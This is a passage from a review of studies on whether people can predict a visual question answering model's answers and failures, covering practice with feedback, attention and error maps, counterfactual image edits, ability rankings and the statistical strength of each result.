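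For failure prediction, each question appeared with the picture people had originally asked it about, while for answer prediction, the researchers paired the question with random pictures to bring out Vicki's odder behaviour. Earlier work had found that the question makes no sense for the picture in about 79% of such random pairs, which would be about 40 of the 50 test items. Random pairs wouldn't work for failure prediction, because a question about an umbrella's colour has no correct answer if the picture doesn't contain an umbrella.

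| | Failure prediction | Answer prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58.29% ("correct") | 13.4% ("no") |
| Vicki's favourite answer to each question | – | 31.43% |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Feedback improved people's failure prediction by 13.09 points and their answer prediction by 29.84. Without feedback, they were a few points better at predicting failures than someone who always guessed that Vicki would be right, and ten points worse at predicting answers than someone who had memorised the seven most common ones. With feedback, they did almost 20 points better than memorising those answers would, so they must have learned something about how Vicki's answers vary with the picture.

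In the 2017 version, only 28 workers took part in the comparison of feedback with no feedback, one for each combination of question, task and condition. Each figure for people in the table averages 350 test judgements from seven workers. If those judgements were independent, the gains from feedback would be 3.8 standard errors for failures and 8.6 for answers, both far above the usual threshold of about two. If judgements by the same worker have a correlation of 0.1, the gains shrink to 1.6 and 3.6 standard errors. This second calculation probably overcorrects, because some of the correlation comes from the question, and both groups had the same seven questions. The effect on answer prediction looks reliable in both cases, and the effect on failure prediction is likely but less certain.

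### Why exact answers improved more

Chandrasekaran and colleagues point out that answer prediction starts out much harder, with 1,000 options instead of two and many pictures that don't fit the question. That leaves more room to improve. Feedback removed about the same share of the mistakes people made without it in both tasks, 35% in failure prediction and 38% in answer prediction.

Some of the improvement in answer prediction came simply from learning Vicki's vocabulary. On "What time is it?", workers learned that Vicki answers with words like "daytime" instead of clock times. One worker who got no feedback believed that Vicki could only "round to the nearest number" on time questions, which was a reasonable guess about a machine but wrong. On "Is it raining?", workers learned that Vicki usually answered "no" whatever the weather. On "How many people are there?", they knew the likely answers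 from the start, but they learned that Vicki relied on the rough layout of the scene and didn't count carefully.

The feedback was also more informative in answer prediction. A worker who learns that Vicki called a green umbrella "white" can start to form a theory about backgrounds, which is much harder for a worker who learns only that Vicki was wrong. One participant in failure prediction wondered whether Vicki could tell the colours of a multi-coloured umbrella apart or was marked wrong for naming only one, and also suspected that it named the brightest colour in the picture. Vicki's answers would have settled both questions, so failure prediction might have improved more if workers had seen them after each guess. The study didn't try this.

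In a variation on the answer task, 14 workers trained on montages of 4 to 16 pictures for which Vicki had given the same answer. They guessed that answer 68.7% of the time during training, compared with 49.3% for people who trained on single pictures. But when tested on single pictures, they scored 41.6%, about ten points lower than the others. The montages made the common pattern obvious, and the researchers suspect that this drew attention away from the details of individual images.

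As anecdotal evidence on longer familiarity, a VQA researcher scored 80% on a shorter version of failure prediction without feedback, and a computer-vision researcher from outside VQA scored 60%.

### Three explanations that didn't help

Some workers also saw one of three explanations, which they were told to use as hints:

- Confidence bars showed how much probability Vicki gave to each of its top five answers, without showing what the answers were.
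- Attention maps covered both the image and the words of the question.
- The Grad-CAM heatmaps were those for Vicki's top answer.

In the 2017 version, these workers also got feedback during training, so they were compared with people who got feedback alone. None of the explanations improved performance on either task by a statistically significant amount, and people were slightly worse at predicting answers with them. In the 2018 study, Chandrasekaran and colleagues also varied whether the explanations appeared during training or testing, and again found no significant difference in any arrangement they tested.

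While piloting the tasks on themselves, the researchers found it easy to "hallucinate patterns" in the explanations that might not exist. Workers who see 50 examples, each with a colourful map, could well do the same. If the map happens to cover the animal's face in the first few successes, a worker may adopt a rule about faces and apply it to the whole test.

The maps also lacked information that workers needed. A bright patch on the umbrella fits the answers "green", "white" and "black" equally. One worker complained that Vicki could be looking at the right spot and still get the answer wrong. Workers saw only the maps from the whole-question level, although the word and phrase levels also feed into the answer.

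### Programs that predict failure

For comparison, Chandrasekaran and colleagues built several automatic failure predictors and ran them on the same test set:

| Predictor | Information it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | none | 58.29% |
| A single cutoff | Vicki's confidence in its top answer, or how spread out its probabilities are | 60% |
| Neural network | the question and image, without Vicki's output | 65% |
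| Neural network | Vicki's probabilities for all 1,000 answers | 81% |

People with feedback scored 75.75%, between the last two. The researchers declined to draw conclusions about the relative abilities of people and machines, because the neural networks trained on about 81,000 examples and each person on 50. People also had an easier task, since they learned about one question at a time.

The table helps explain why the confidence bars failed. A cutoff on Vicki's top confidence beat always predicting that Vicki would be right by less than two points, so a worker who relied on the tallest bar could gain almost nothing. The network that scored 81% was also given the answer that each probability belonged to, so it could learn, for example, that a confident "2" is less reliable than a confident "dog". The bars left out these labels for a good reason, since anyone who can see both the picture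 and the answer can check whether the answer is right. The researchers suggested that the network's score might be a good explanation to show people, but they didn't test it.

Agrawal and colleagues had also found that, for the same type of model, a test item's distance from its nearest neighbours in the training data was enough to predict 66.7% of the mistakes. The model was more likely to get unfamiliar items wrong. People in the Vicki study had no access to the training data, but a worker could perhaps learn something similar by noticing that Vicki struggles with unusual scenes.

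Predicting failure from the question and image alone still works to some extent on much newer systems. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) tested three small commercial models, GPT-5 Nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 4.5 Haiku. Its predictor used a separate open model's internal representation of each question and image, along with that model's uncertainty, and reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.81. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success (0.5 for guessing), so these figures aren't comparable to the accuracies above.

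False alarms were common because failures were rare. For GPT-5 Nano, the predictor caught 67% of the failures, but only a quarter of its warnings were correct. Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) train a similar kind of predictor in *ViLU* and still call failure prediction for such models an open challenge.

Hou and colleagues also found that when two of their models missed the same question, they made the same type of error 71% to 76% of the time, according to labels from a larger model. This fits an informal observation by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that people who had learned to predict one VQA model could apply the skill to another.

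### How strong is the null result?

According to the abstract of the 2018 paper, explanations do not make a VQA model more predictable. The data support only the weaker claim that any benefit was too small or too inconsistent for this study to detect.

Each explanation in the 2017 version had two workers per question and task, so 14 people with an explanation were compared with 7 who had feedback alone. If their judgements were independent, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 8 points in failure prediction and 9 in answer prediction. If judgements by the same worker had a correlation of 0.1, the gains would have to be about 19 and 22 points to have the same chance of detection. On that pessimistic assumption, the study would probably have missed a gain in failure prediction as large as the one from feedback. The 2018 study was larger, but its 280 workers averaged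 only 20 per question and task, spread over all the combinations of feedback and explanation. The confidence intervals overlapped, as one would expect with groups this small whether or not the explanations had some effect.

However, even an underpowered study should tend to find slightly higher scores with a useful display than without it. Here some scores were lower with the displays, which counts against a large benefit from these three.

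The design also made it hard for explanations to help. Everyone in the 2017 comparison had already received feedback on 50 examples of a single question, which may have taught them most of what a heatmap could have. Explanations would have had more room to help without feedback, or with a different question every time. The seven questions are short, and most need only one step, so there was little reasoning to display. The study also covers only one model, from 2016, with unusually strong tendencies. A display like Stack-NMN's, which names its steps, might have done better on longer questions.

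Related studies give mixed evidence. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports a randomized trial in which people estimated ages from images with a model's help. Seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate, but heatmaps, even random ones, did not significantly change their accuracy or trust. By contrast, *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) found that explanations helped people predict a VQA model's behaviour. Chandrasekaran's doctoral thesis, *Towards natural human-AI interactions in vision and language* (2019), reports evidence that explanations can help a lay person work with a neural network towards a goal, which is a different task from predicting its output.

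### Practice with newer systems

The finding about practice has held up fairly well in other settings. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) revisited an earlier attempt to teach people where a language model tends to fail, which hadn't made them more accurate when they answered questions with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues instead measured whether people could anticipate the model's errors, and found that the teaching did help with this. Both results can hold because someone can know that a model will get an algebra problem wrong and still be unable to solve it.

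Their data also suggest that better models may have fewer patterns of failure for people to learn. They sorted school maths problems by the skill each one required and looked for skills where a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5 had five such skills, which accounted for 37.6% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11.2%. A person who had learned that one weakness would still be surprised by most of GPT-4o's mistakes, whereas Vicki's habits showed up across many questions.

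People also differ in how much they gain from practice. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found that users with fluent or intermediate language skills got steadily better at judging a translation system as they used it, while those with basic skills struggled. Showing a transcript of the speech helped people form an accurate picture of the system, but highlighting suspected errors encouraged them to rely on it too much.

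Models can learn from feedback about themselves, too. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) asked 26 open models to predict their own accuracy on different kinds of visual question. 25 of the 26 made better predictions when the prompt included a record of 15 past questions and results. But the more accurate models did only about as well as they would have by repeating the success rate in the record, and the less accurate ones mostly predicted a higher rate than the record showed.

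## Helpfulness ratings, attention maps and error maps

Chandrasekaran and colleagues found no measurable benefit from attention maps or two other displays. Alipour, Schulze and colleagues tested a wider range of explanations in *A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) and reported that they helped. Participants rated each explanation just before making a prediction, so ratings can be compared with accuracy trial by trial. Predictions that followed high ratings were more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Some of the same researchers then studied why attention maps mislead people and tested two remedies, error maps and edited images.

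### Ninety people in six groups

The model dated from 2017 and chose among 3,000 possible answers. Alipour and colleagues used 3,969 image-question pairs, leaving out yes-or-no and counting questions. Ninety participants, in groups of 15, each judged as many pairs as they could in up to an hour.

| Group | What participants saw besides the image and question | Trials | Trials per person |
|---|---|---|---|
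| Control | nothing | 4,124 | 275 |
| Spatial attention | a heatmap | 1,826 | 122 |
| Active attention | a heatmap they could redraw | 1,021 | 68 |
| Semantic | boxes around attended objects, a diagram of how the objects relate, and short descriptions | 1,261 | 84 |
| Object attention | a heatmap that follows the outlines of objects | 1,435 | 96 |
| All explanations | all of the explanation types | 846 | 56 |

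On a trial with an explanation, participants first rated how much it helped them with the prediction. They then predicted whether the model would be right and stated their confidence. Next, they saw the correct answer and the model's top five answers with their probabilities. Finally, they rated how much they had relied on the explanation. The five explanation groups alternated between blocks of five trials with explanations and blocks of five without.

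Some of these explanations come only partly from the model. The boxes, diagrams and descriptions are annotations that people made for Visual Genome, a large collection of photographs, and the system used the model's attention to choose which ones to show. A description such as "a man riding a wave" may therefore be plausible without reflecting how the model reached its answer. The object heatmaps also used a separate image network that played no part in producing the answer.

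### A gain on the model's failures

The explanation groups predicted more accurately than the control group, but the difference was clear only when the model was wrong (p < 0.0001, compared with p = 0.061 when it was right). The accuracies appear only in a bar chart, so the size of the gain is hard to judge precisely.

The groups also worked at very different speeds. If everyone used the full hour, people in the control group spent about 13 seconds on each trial and people with all the explanations spent about 64. This could bias the comparison in either direction. Participants got feedback after every trial, so the control group had more than twice as much practice as any other group, and practice had helped a great deal in the Vicki study. But people who studied and rated an explanation may have noticed more of what could go wrong just because they looked at the picture for longer. A control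 group with an unrelated rating task would have helped to separate these effects.

The group that saw all the explanations was no more accurate than the other groups. In interviews afterwards, some participants said there was too much information or that the explanations contradicted each other.

### Helpful when right, misleading when wrong

The abstract says that ratings were "strongly correlated with human prediction accuracy" and takes this as a sign that the explanations work. The results section is more complicated. When the model was right, people who rated an explanation as more helpful also made better predictions. When it was wrong, higher ratings went with worse predictions. The conclusion repeats this, and describes the explanations that people ranked as more helpful as "more misleading" in cases where the model failed. (The caption of the relevant graph labels the two panels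 the other way round, but the results section and the conclusion agree on the direction.)

One would expect this pattern if a convincing explanation mainly makes people expect success. Suppose people predict success 80% of the time after an explanation they rate as helpful and 50% of the time after one they rate as unhelpful, whether or not the model is right. Their accuracy is then 80% after helpful explanations and 50% after unhelpful ones when the model succeeds, and 20% and 50%, respectively, when it fails.

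If this model is right on 60% of the items, people's overall accuracy is 56% after helpful explanations and 50% after unhelpful ones. The ratings therefore correlate with accuracy even though they contain no information about whether the model will be right. If the model is right on 40% of the items, the figures become 44% and 50%, and the correlation turns negative. An overall correlation between ratings and accuracy can depend on how often the model succeeds, so it is weak evidence about the explanations unless researchers analyse successes and failures separately. A later section treats this tendency to accept answers more formally.

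Alipour and colleagues don't report how often people predicted success at each rating, so there may be more in their data than the simple account covers. But that account fits the reversal, which the abstract omits.

Hase and Bansal made a similar comparison on text and tabular data in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. With each counterfactual prediction, they asked participants "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" on a scale from 1 to 7, and told them to ignore whether the model was correct. They found no evidence that ratings predicted how accurate participants' predictions were. A rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points for text, and between −2.6 and +5.3 for tables, so the results don't rule out a modest link. A display that combined several explanations got some of the highest ratings but didn't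 clearly improve participants' predictions.

When the model was wrong, participants did well if they had relied heavily on the explanations or ignored them altogether. According to the interviews, those who ignored them went by their memory of similar trials.

### Fifteen people are not four thousand

Alipour and colleagues used chi-squared tests, which treat every trial as independent. But the control group's 4,124 trials came from only 15 people.

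A standard formula shows how much this matters. If $n$ judgements come in equal batches of $m$ per person, and judgements by the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the control group's 4,124 trials are worth about 145, and the 846 trials of the group with all explanations are worth about 129. No number of trials could get a group of 15 past 150. A correlation of 0.1 doesn't require extreme differences between people. It would arise if individuals' rates of spotting failures typically fell about 16 points above or below an average of 50%.

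In a simple comparison of two groups, a p-value of 0.0001 corresponds to a gap of 3.9 standard errors. If each person made 50 judgements on failures, a correlation of 0.1 between the same person's judgements would shrink the gap to 1.6 standard errors, which isn't significant, while a correlation of 0.02 would shrink it to 2.8, which is still significant. The reported p-value was below 0.0001, so the original gap could have been larger. The gain on failures may well be real, but the evidence for it is far weaker than the p-value suggests. The evidence on successes, where the p-value was 0.061, is weaker still.

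Hase and Bansal used a better method, which repeatedly resamples people and test items, rather than individual responses, to see how much the result varies. For 1,144 responses on text with an average accuracy of about 63%, their margin of error was 7.1 points, compared with 2.8 from the simple formula for independent judgements. Part of the difference arises because they used the same few items for everyone, which is less of a problem with 3,969 pairs.

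### Redrawing the model's attention

People in the active-attention group first used the model's own heatmap to predict whether it would be right, then saw the result. Next, they drew a new heatmap, which the system multiplied into the model's image features, strengthening the areas they had marked and weakening the rest. They tried to correct the model if it had been wrong, or to make it give a different answer if it had been right.

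The group was more confident in its first predictions than the other explanation groups, but less accurate on average. Alipour and colleagues conclude from the extra confidence that interactive explanations are effective at building a better mental model. Their accuracy results don't support this, and higher confidence without higher accuracy is closer to a warning sign.

They suggest that people could change what the model took from the image but not what it took from the question, and that one attempt per picture may have been too few. The group also had less practice, completing only 68 trials per person compared with 122 for the group that saw the same kind of heatmap without redrawing it. People did get better at predicting the outcome of their own edits, but by then they already knew whether the model had answered the original question correctly, which makes the second prediction easier.

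Letting people edit the input doesn't guarantee that they predict the model better either. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could freely edit a text during training and watch the model's prediction and its explanation change. They still predicted new outputs only slightly better than chance, and explanations didn't help. This was true even for a simple linear model that adds up a weight for each word, a type researchers usually call interpretable by design.

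### Looking in the right place and getting it wrong

In *Knowing What VQA Does Not*, Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021) try to explain why attention maps don't help people predict failures. Their example is a photograph of a dump truck with the question "What kind of truck is this?" The model's attention is on the truck, but it answers "pickup". Someone who sees only the heatmap would probably expect a correct answer.

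Their model was a transformer with 4 layers of 12 attention heads each, so there were 48 attention maps they could display. Following common practice, the researchers averaged the maps from the last layer into one heatmap. They recruited online workers to predict whether the model would be right, with a bonus that depended on the workers' accuracy. Workers were right 57.18% of the time without a heatmap and 56.87% with one.

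To see how people read the maps, Ray and colleagues used an existing dataset of where people looked when answering the same questions. They defined a map's relevance as its rank correlation with the map of where people looked. This correlation is 1 if the image regions have the same order of importance in both maps and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

The more relevant the map, the more often workers expected the model to be right. But average relevance was nearly the same when the model was right (0.32) as when it was wrong (0.31), so relevance did not help workers predict whether the model was right.

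Newer vision-language models have much the same problem. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, tested four of them on questions about text in photographs. They compared the attention inside the box containing the answer with the average for other boxes of the same size. In most layers, the box containing the answer received more attention than that average, by a similar amount whether the model answered correctly or not.

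Often the models attended to the right region but couldn't make out the detail. One model, asked for a word in a picture, answered "ama" instead of "moma". When the researchers also gave the models an enlarged crop of the correct region, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the smallest text rose from 39% to 70%. An attention map can't reveal this kind of failure because the model already attends to the right region.

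*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) found almost no correlation between the sharpness of a model's attention map and whether its answer was correct. It tested three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on 3,090 examples. Correctness had a correlation of 0.001 with the number of separate bright patches and −0.012 with a measure of how widely attention was spread. Some people might still judge a map by its sharpness, assuming that a model with one tight focus is likely to be right.

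A simple classifier that used the models' internal states did far better, with an AUROC above 0.95 for two of the three models on yes-or-no questions about which objects were present. A more complex classifier given all 32 layers of attention reached 0.725, so attention contains some information about correctness, but not in a form that a viewer could see in a heatmap.

Attention still matters to the answer. Mann and colleagues found that hiding the 30% of the image that got the most attention lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in two of the models they tested. *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) also found that, within a series of related models, those that attended more to the target region were more accurate, and that weakening this attention made answers worse. Attending to the right region helps a model answer correctly, but models usually attend to it anyway, so this attention doesn't distinguish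 their correct answers from their wrong ones very well.

*Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?* (Xing, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) shows that when LLaVA-1.5 answers counting questions, it can give a right or wrong answer whether it focuses on the right or wrong part of the picture. Someone who relies on the heatmap to judge the answer will therefore be wrong when the model focuses on the relevant parts but miscounts, and also when it focuses on irrelevant parts but counts correctly.

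### How error maps work

Ray and colleagues proposed adding a second heatmap that shows where the model is likely to make a mistake. They compute it in two stages.

The first stage is a failure predictor, a small network trained to predict whether the VQA model will answer incorrectly. It takes in the image features, the question, the model's attention weights and the model's scores for all 3,129 possible answers. It condenses each of these into 96 numbers, joins them and outputs a probability of failure. It was about 70% accurate.

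The second stage applies Grad-CAM to the failure predictor, using the predicted failure as the score. The error map highlights the regions that pushed the predictor towards predicting failure. In the truck example, both maps cover the truck, so a viewer can infer that the model is attending to the truck and is likely to get it wrong, and expect a mistake. If the error map falls on another part of the picture, the viewer has more reason to expect success.

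Unlike the ordinary attention map, the error map differs noticeably between wrong answers (average relevance 0.28) and right ones (0.21). But it explains the failure predictor, which is a separate network from the VQA model. It may highlight the truck because trucks often cause mistakes, without reflecting how the VQA model processed this particular truck. Ray and colleagues say they aimed for helpfulness, not faithfulness.

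The researchers paired the error map with one of two new attention maps. The first was the candidate, out of 48, whose relevance differed most between successes and failures on a separate set of examples. The second came from the failure predictor, which they trained to imitate the human maps, rather than directly from the VQA model's attention. It looked the most human by far, but its training made it look human for wrong answers too, with a relevance of 0.54, against 0.57 for right answers. On its own, it was less useful than the first map for telling successes from failures.

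### What the combination changed

Each of the four groups judged between 450 and 792 image-question pairs, with five workers per pair.

| Display | Overall accuracy | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.18% | 64.02% | 49.31% |
| Ordinary attention map | 56.87% | 63.16% | 49.56% |
| Selected attention map and error map | 60.00% | 59.53% | 60.42% |
| Human-like attention map and error map | 60.13% | 65.21% | 55.06% |

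Both combinations improved overall accuracy by about three points. With the selected map, workers' accuracy rose 11 points on failures but fell 4.5 points on successes, so part of the gain came from predicting failure more often. The result for the human-like map is clearer, since workers improved slightly on successes and by almost six points on failures.

The mix of items differed across the four groups. Judging from the figures, the model was right on about 54% of the pairs in the first two groups, 47% in the third and 50% in the fourth. This difference doesn't explain the gain, which is still above three points if successes and failures count equally in every group.

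A gain of three points is small, and the statistical evidence for it is modest. If all judgements were independent, the two combinations would beat having no explanation by 2.1 and 2.5 standard errors. But five people judged each pair, and they probably found the same pairs easy or difficult. If judgements of the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the differences shrink to 1.6 and 1.9 standard errors, before accounting for each worker judging many pairs.

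The abstract claims a much larger benefit, "an expected 30%". This number comes from an extrapolation. Ray and colleagues had devised a score for how helpful a set of heatmaps should be, based on how far average relevance differs between the model's successes and failures:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{right}} - \bar r_{\text{wrong}}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

For error maps, the sign is reversed. The examples in the user study happened to score lower than the full test set, so the researchers looked for subsets of the study whose scores resembled those of the full set. The 30% is the difference in workers' accuracy between such subsets. The measured difference between the human-like combination and the ordinary attention map is 3.3 points, or about 6% in relative terms.

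The correlation between the helpfulness score and workers' accuracy was above 0.97, according to the abstract. But the researchers calculated it from averages over groups of examples, sampled to have different levels of user accuracy. Averaging removes most of the noise in individual judgements and makes correlations look much stronger. Since people expect success when a map is relevant, they will do well on any set of examples where relevant maps go with right answers. The score may be useful for discarding bad heatmaps before paying for a user study, but it is little help in predicting how well someone will do on a single picture.

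Ray and colleagues also show that the score is easy to game. A heatmap that always highlights the centre of the image scores 2.35, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary attention map. A fake map that highlights the centre when the failure predictor predicts success, and random places when it predicts failure, scores 14.51, far higher than any real map. The fake map doesn't explain the model's reasoning and only passes on the predictor's prediction, disguised as a heatmap.

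The predictor behind the error maps was about 70% accurate, while people who saw the maps were about 60% accurate. If the predictor does equally well on the study's items, a plain message saying "this answer is probably wrong" would have helped people more. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had suggested showing people such a score, but neither study tried it. The heatmap might still help people learn something general about where the model goes wrong. One could test this by removing it and seeing whether they predict better afterwards.

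It also isn't clear how much of the gain came from the error map, because both groups that saw one saw a new attention map too.

Heatmaps may work better on documents than on photographs. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) describes a system that highlights the parts of a page relevant to the question and draws a rectangle around the answer. In its user evaluation, participants could reliably tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, and they often recovered the correct answer from the visual explanations alone. This is probably because a person can read the text inside the rectangle and check whether it answers the question, whereas a highlighted truck in a photograph doesn't show whether the model classified it as a pickup.

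### Removing objects from the picture

The same research group, which also studied whether people can rank a model's abilities, next moved from heatmaps to examples of how changing a picture changes a model's answer. *Question-Conditioned Counterfactual Image Generation for VQA* (2019) had already proposed making the smallest realistic edit that changes the answer, such as turning a yellow bus white, in the hope that this would help people understand the model.

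In *Improving Users' Mental Model with Attention-directed Counterfactual Edits*, Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2021) tested a simpler kind of edit with human participants. They took an attention map and drew a box around a region with high or low attention, resizing the box if necessary to cover 10% to 20% of the image. An image-generating network then filled the box to match its surroundings, which usually made the object in it disappear. The edited images sometimes had visible flaws.

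In one example, the model is asked what sport is being played and correctly answers "tennis". It answers "baseball" for a different photograph, of a baseball game, which suggests that it can recognise sports. But it also answers "baseball" when the edit removes the racket from the tennis picture, which reveals a weakness that the baseball photograph doesn't.

In the first task, workers predicted whether an edit to a picture would change the model's answer. They all saw the original picture and answer, and one group also saw the model's answers after two other edits to the same picture. The edits removed the regions that had received the least, a medium amount or the most attention from people answering the question. The scores below give equal weight to cases where the answer changed and cases where it didn't, so guessing would score 50%.

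| Region removed in the test | Without examples | With two edited examples |
|---|---|---|
| Least attended | 54.23% | 62.52% |
| Middling | 56.29% | 66.38% |
| Most attended | 62.91% | 66.01% |
| All tests together | 61.30% | 66.98% |

The examples helped least when the test removed the most important region. People can often guess without help that the answer to a question about a racket will change if the racket is gone. The examples helped more with the other regions, but workers could improve there without understanding much about the model. If removing the most important object didn't change the model's answer, removing an unimportant one probably won't either. Workers could learn from the two examples how stable the answer was and use that to predict the effect of the third edit.

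### Edited, retrieved and random examples

The second task was a harder test of what people had learned. Workers predicted whether the model would answer the same question correctly about a different, unedited photograph. Each worker went through 20 such episodes. Besides the model's answer to an original picture, most groups saw two further examples:

| Examples shown | Accuracy when the model was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Average of the two |
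|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.42% | 45.60% | 58.01% |
| Random images with random questions | 78.26% | 46.30% | 62.28% |
| Edits guided by human attention | 73.14% | 54.48% | 63.81% |
| Edits guided by the model's attention | 77.16% | 42.81% | 59.98% |
| Retrieved photographs with a different answer | 85.88% | 43.84% | 64.86% |

Alipour and colleagues conclude that controlled examples teach people more than random ones. The table shows that random examples already provided most of the benefit, improving the average by 4.3 points even though they were unrelated to the test question. But they also gave workers 40 additional examples of the model's behaviour over 20 episodes, so the improvement may again just be the effect of practice.

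Edits guided by human attention added 1.5 points over random examples, and retrieved photographs added 2.6. The paper gives no significance tests for these differences. They would be 1.7 and 2.3 standard errors if all judgements were independent, but each worker made 20 predictions, so the true figures are probably lower. It's therefore unclear whether either kind of example is better than a random one.

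Workers who saw the retrieved photographs had the highest average, but they got better only at recognising successes and spotted slightly fewer failures than people who saw no examples. This group was also smaller, with 2,560 predictions compared with about 5,500 in each of the others, and its test items were easier for the model, which got 64% of them right compared with 52% to 54% in the other groups. Averaging the scores for successes and failures corrects for their different shares, but the failures in this group may still have been harder to anticipate.

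Of the examples, only the edits guided by human attention clearly helped people spot failures, raising the rate from 45.6% to 54.5%. Spotting failures is arguably the more useful skill, since people tend to start out too optimistic about these models. But producing these edits takes a lot of work, because someone has to record where people look for every question.

People who saw edits guided by the model's own attention did worse than people who saw random examples and found fewer failures than people who saw none. These edits would take less work to make, and they might seem more faithful because they remove what the model attended to. Alipour and colleagues don't explain the result. Possibly a map averaged from the last layer of a transformer is a poor guide to which object matters. Ray and colleagues produced maps in the same way, and these had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human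 attention. An edit based on such a map may remove a patch of background and leave the racket in place. If the model then still answers "tennis", the worker has learned very little.

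## Judging what a VQA model can and cannot do

Predicting single answers helps someone who checks a model's output one question at a time, but deciding whether to use the model requires more general knowledge, such as whether it can count or tell colours apart. A few studies have therefore asked people to judge a model's abilities rather than predict its next answer.

People can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. A person may know that a model counts badly but be unable to say which pictures it will miscount. A person who predicts single answers well may know little about what else the model can do, having learned only one narrow habit, like the workers who practised on 50 pictures with the same question.

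In their work on edited images, Alipour and colleagues give an example of how someone might infer a model's abilities from its answers. A person who watches a model miscount oranges as their number changes will learn that it is bad at counting them.

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) calls this step the "human generalization function". The researchers showed people how a language model had answered one question, then asked whether this changed what they expected from it on another. They argue that a model that beats its rival on every individual question can still do worse in practice if people generalise badly and give it questions it can't answer.

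### Ranking a model's abilities

Alipour, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of explanations on AI competency prediction in VQA*, asked people to rank a VQA model's abilities and correlated the rankings with the model's measured performance. Each group of participants saw only one kind of explanation. The study compared two models, one of them new. The new model used BERT, a language network pre-trained on large amounts of text, and represented the image both as regions and as separate objects. The researchers report that the BERT-based explanations and the object features improved people's predictions of the model's strengths.

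A ranking score rewards people for getting the order right. The standard one is Spearman's rank correlation. If there are $k$ abilities, and $d_i$ is the difference between a person's rank for ability $i$ and its true rank, the score is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0. A single person's score is very noisy when there are few abilities to rank. With five, more than a fifth of random rankings score 0.5 or higher, so researchers need many people to get a reliable average.

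The score also doesn't measure whether someone's guesses are too high or too low overall. Suppose a model gets 60% of colour questions right, 50% of sport questions and 40% of counting questions. Someone who guesses 95%, 90% and 85% has a perfect ranking but would trust the model far too much. It is also possible to get the average right and the ranking wrong. When *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* asked models to predict their own accuracy, GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86% and actually averaged 87%. But it predicted its lowest accuracy for searching high-resolution images, which was one of its best tasks, at 94%.

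In the same work, the same kinds of task tended to be hard for every model, which is a bigger problem for rankings. The average accuracy of the other models correctly predicted which of two kinds of visual task a given model would do worse on in 94% of cases, with larger gaps counting for more. The models' own predictions were correct in 52%. Someone who knew what such models generally do badly could therefore rank one model's abilities very well without knowing anything specific about it. These are 2026 models, and the ones from 2020 may have had less in common.

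To correct for this, the researchers first used the other models' average accuracy to estimate how well a model should do on each kind of task. They subtracted this estimate from the model's actual accuracy to find where it is unusually strong or weak. They made the same adjustment to the model's predictions about itself and correlated the two sets of differences. The average correlation was 0.12, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.28, so the predictions contained little if any information specific to the model making them. The same calculation would work on human rankings.

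The 2020 study's comparison between models is also hard to interpret, because changing the model changes both the abilities people have to rank and the explanations they see. If the new model's strengths happen to match what people already expect of a machine, people will rank its abilities more accurately even if they learn nothing from the explanations. The clearest evidence would come from comparing people who see a model's explanations with people who judge the same model without them.

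### Taking away colour

In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) took away the models' ability to see colour and tested whether people noticed. The models had been trained on colour images, but the researchers gave them greyscale versions for half of the test items. Participants always saw the images in colour and weren't told about the change. Sieker and colleagues compare this to a camera whose colour sensor breaks after the model has been trained.

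The items came from two datasets. VQA-X adds explanations written by people to questions about everyday photographs. CLEVR-X does the same for CLEVR's coloured blocks, but a program builds the explanations from the description of the scene. Three models learned to produce similar explanations:

- NLX-GPT, which the researchers used on both datasets, writes its answer and explanation together in one sentence.
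- Uni-NLX has the same design but trained on a wider range of explanation datasets. It answered only the CLEVR-X questions.
- PJ-X picks an answer first and then writes an explanation for it. It answered only the VQA-X questions.

Sieker and colleagues chose 128 items, half from each dataset, using only questions that a model answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale, so each error can be attributed to the missing colour. As a result, participants saw a wrong answer with every greyscale item and a right answer with every colour item.

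The researchers ran two experiments on the online platform Prolific, with 80 people in each. Participants in Experiment A saw the image, the question and the answer, while those in Experiment X also saw the explanation. Each participant judged 32 items, for 2,560 judgements per experiment. They first said whether the answer was correct. Then they rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that the AI correctly recognised shapes, colours and materials, that it understood the general scene, and that it was competent overall. They could also answer "I don't know". Participants in Experiment X also rated the explanation for fluency and for how well it fitted the answer and the image.

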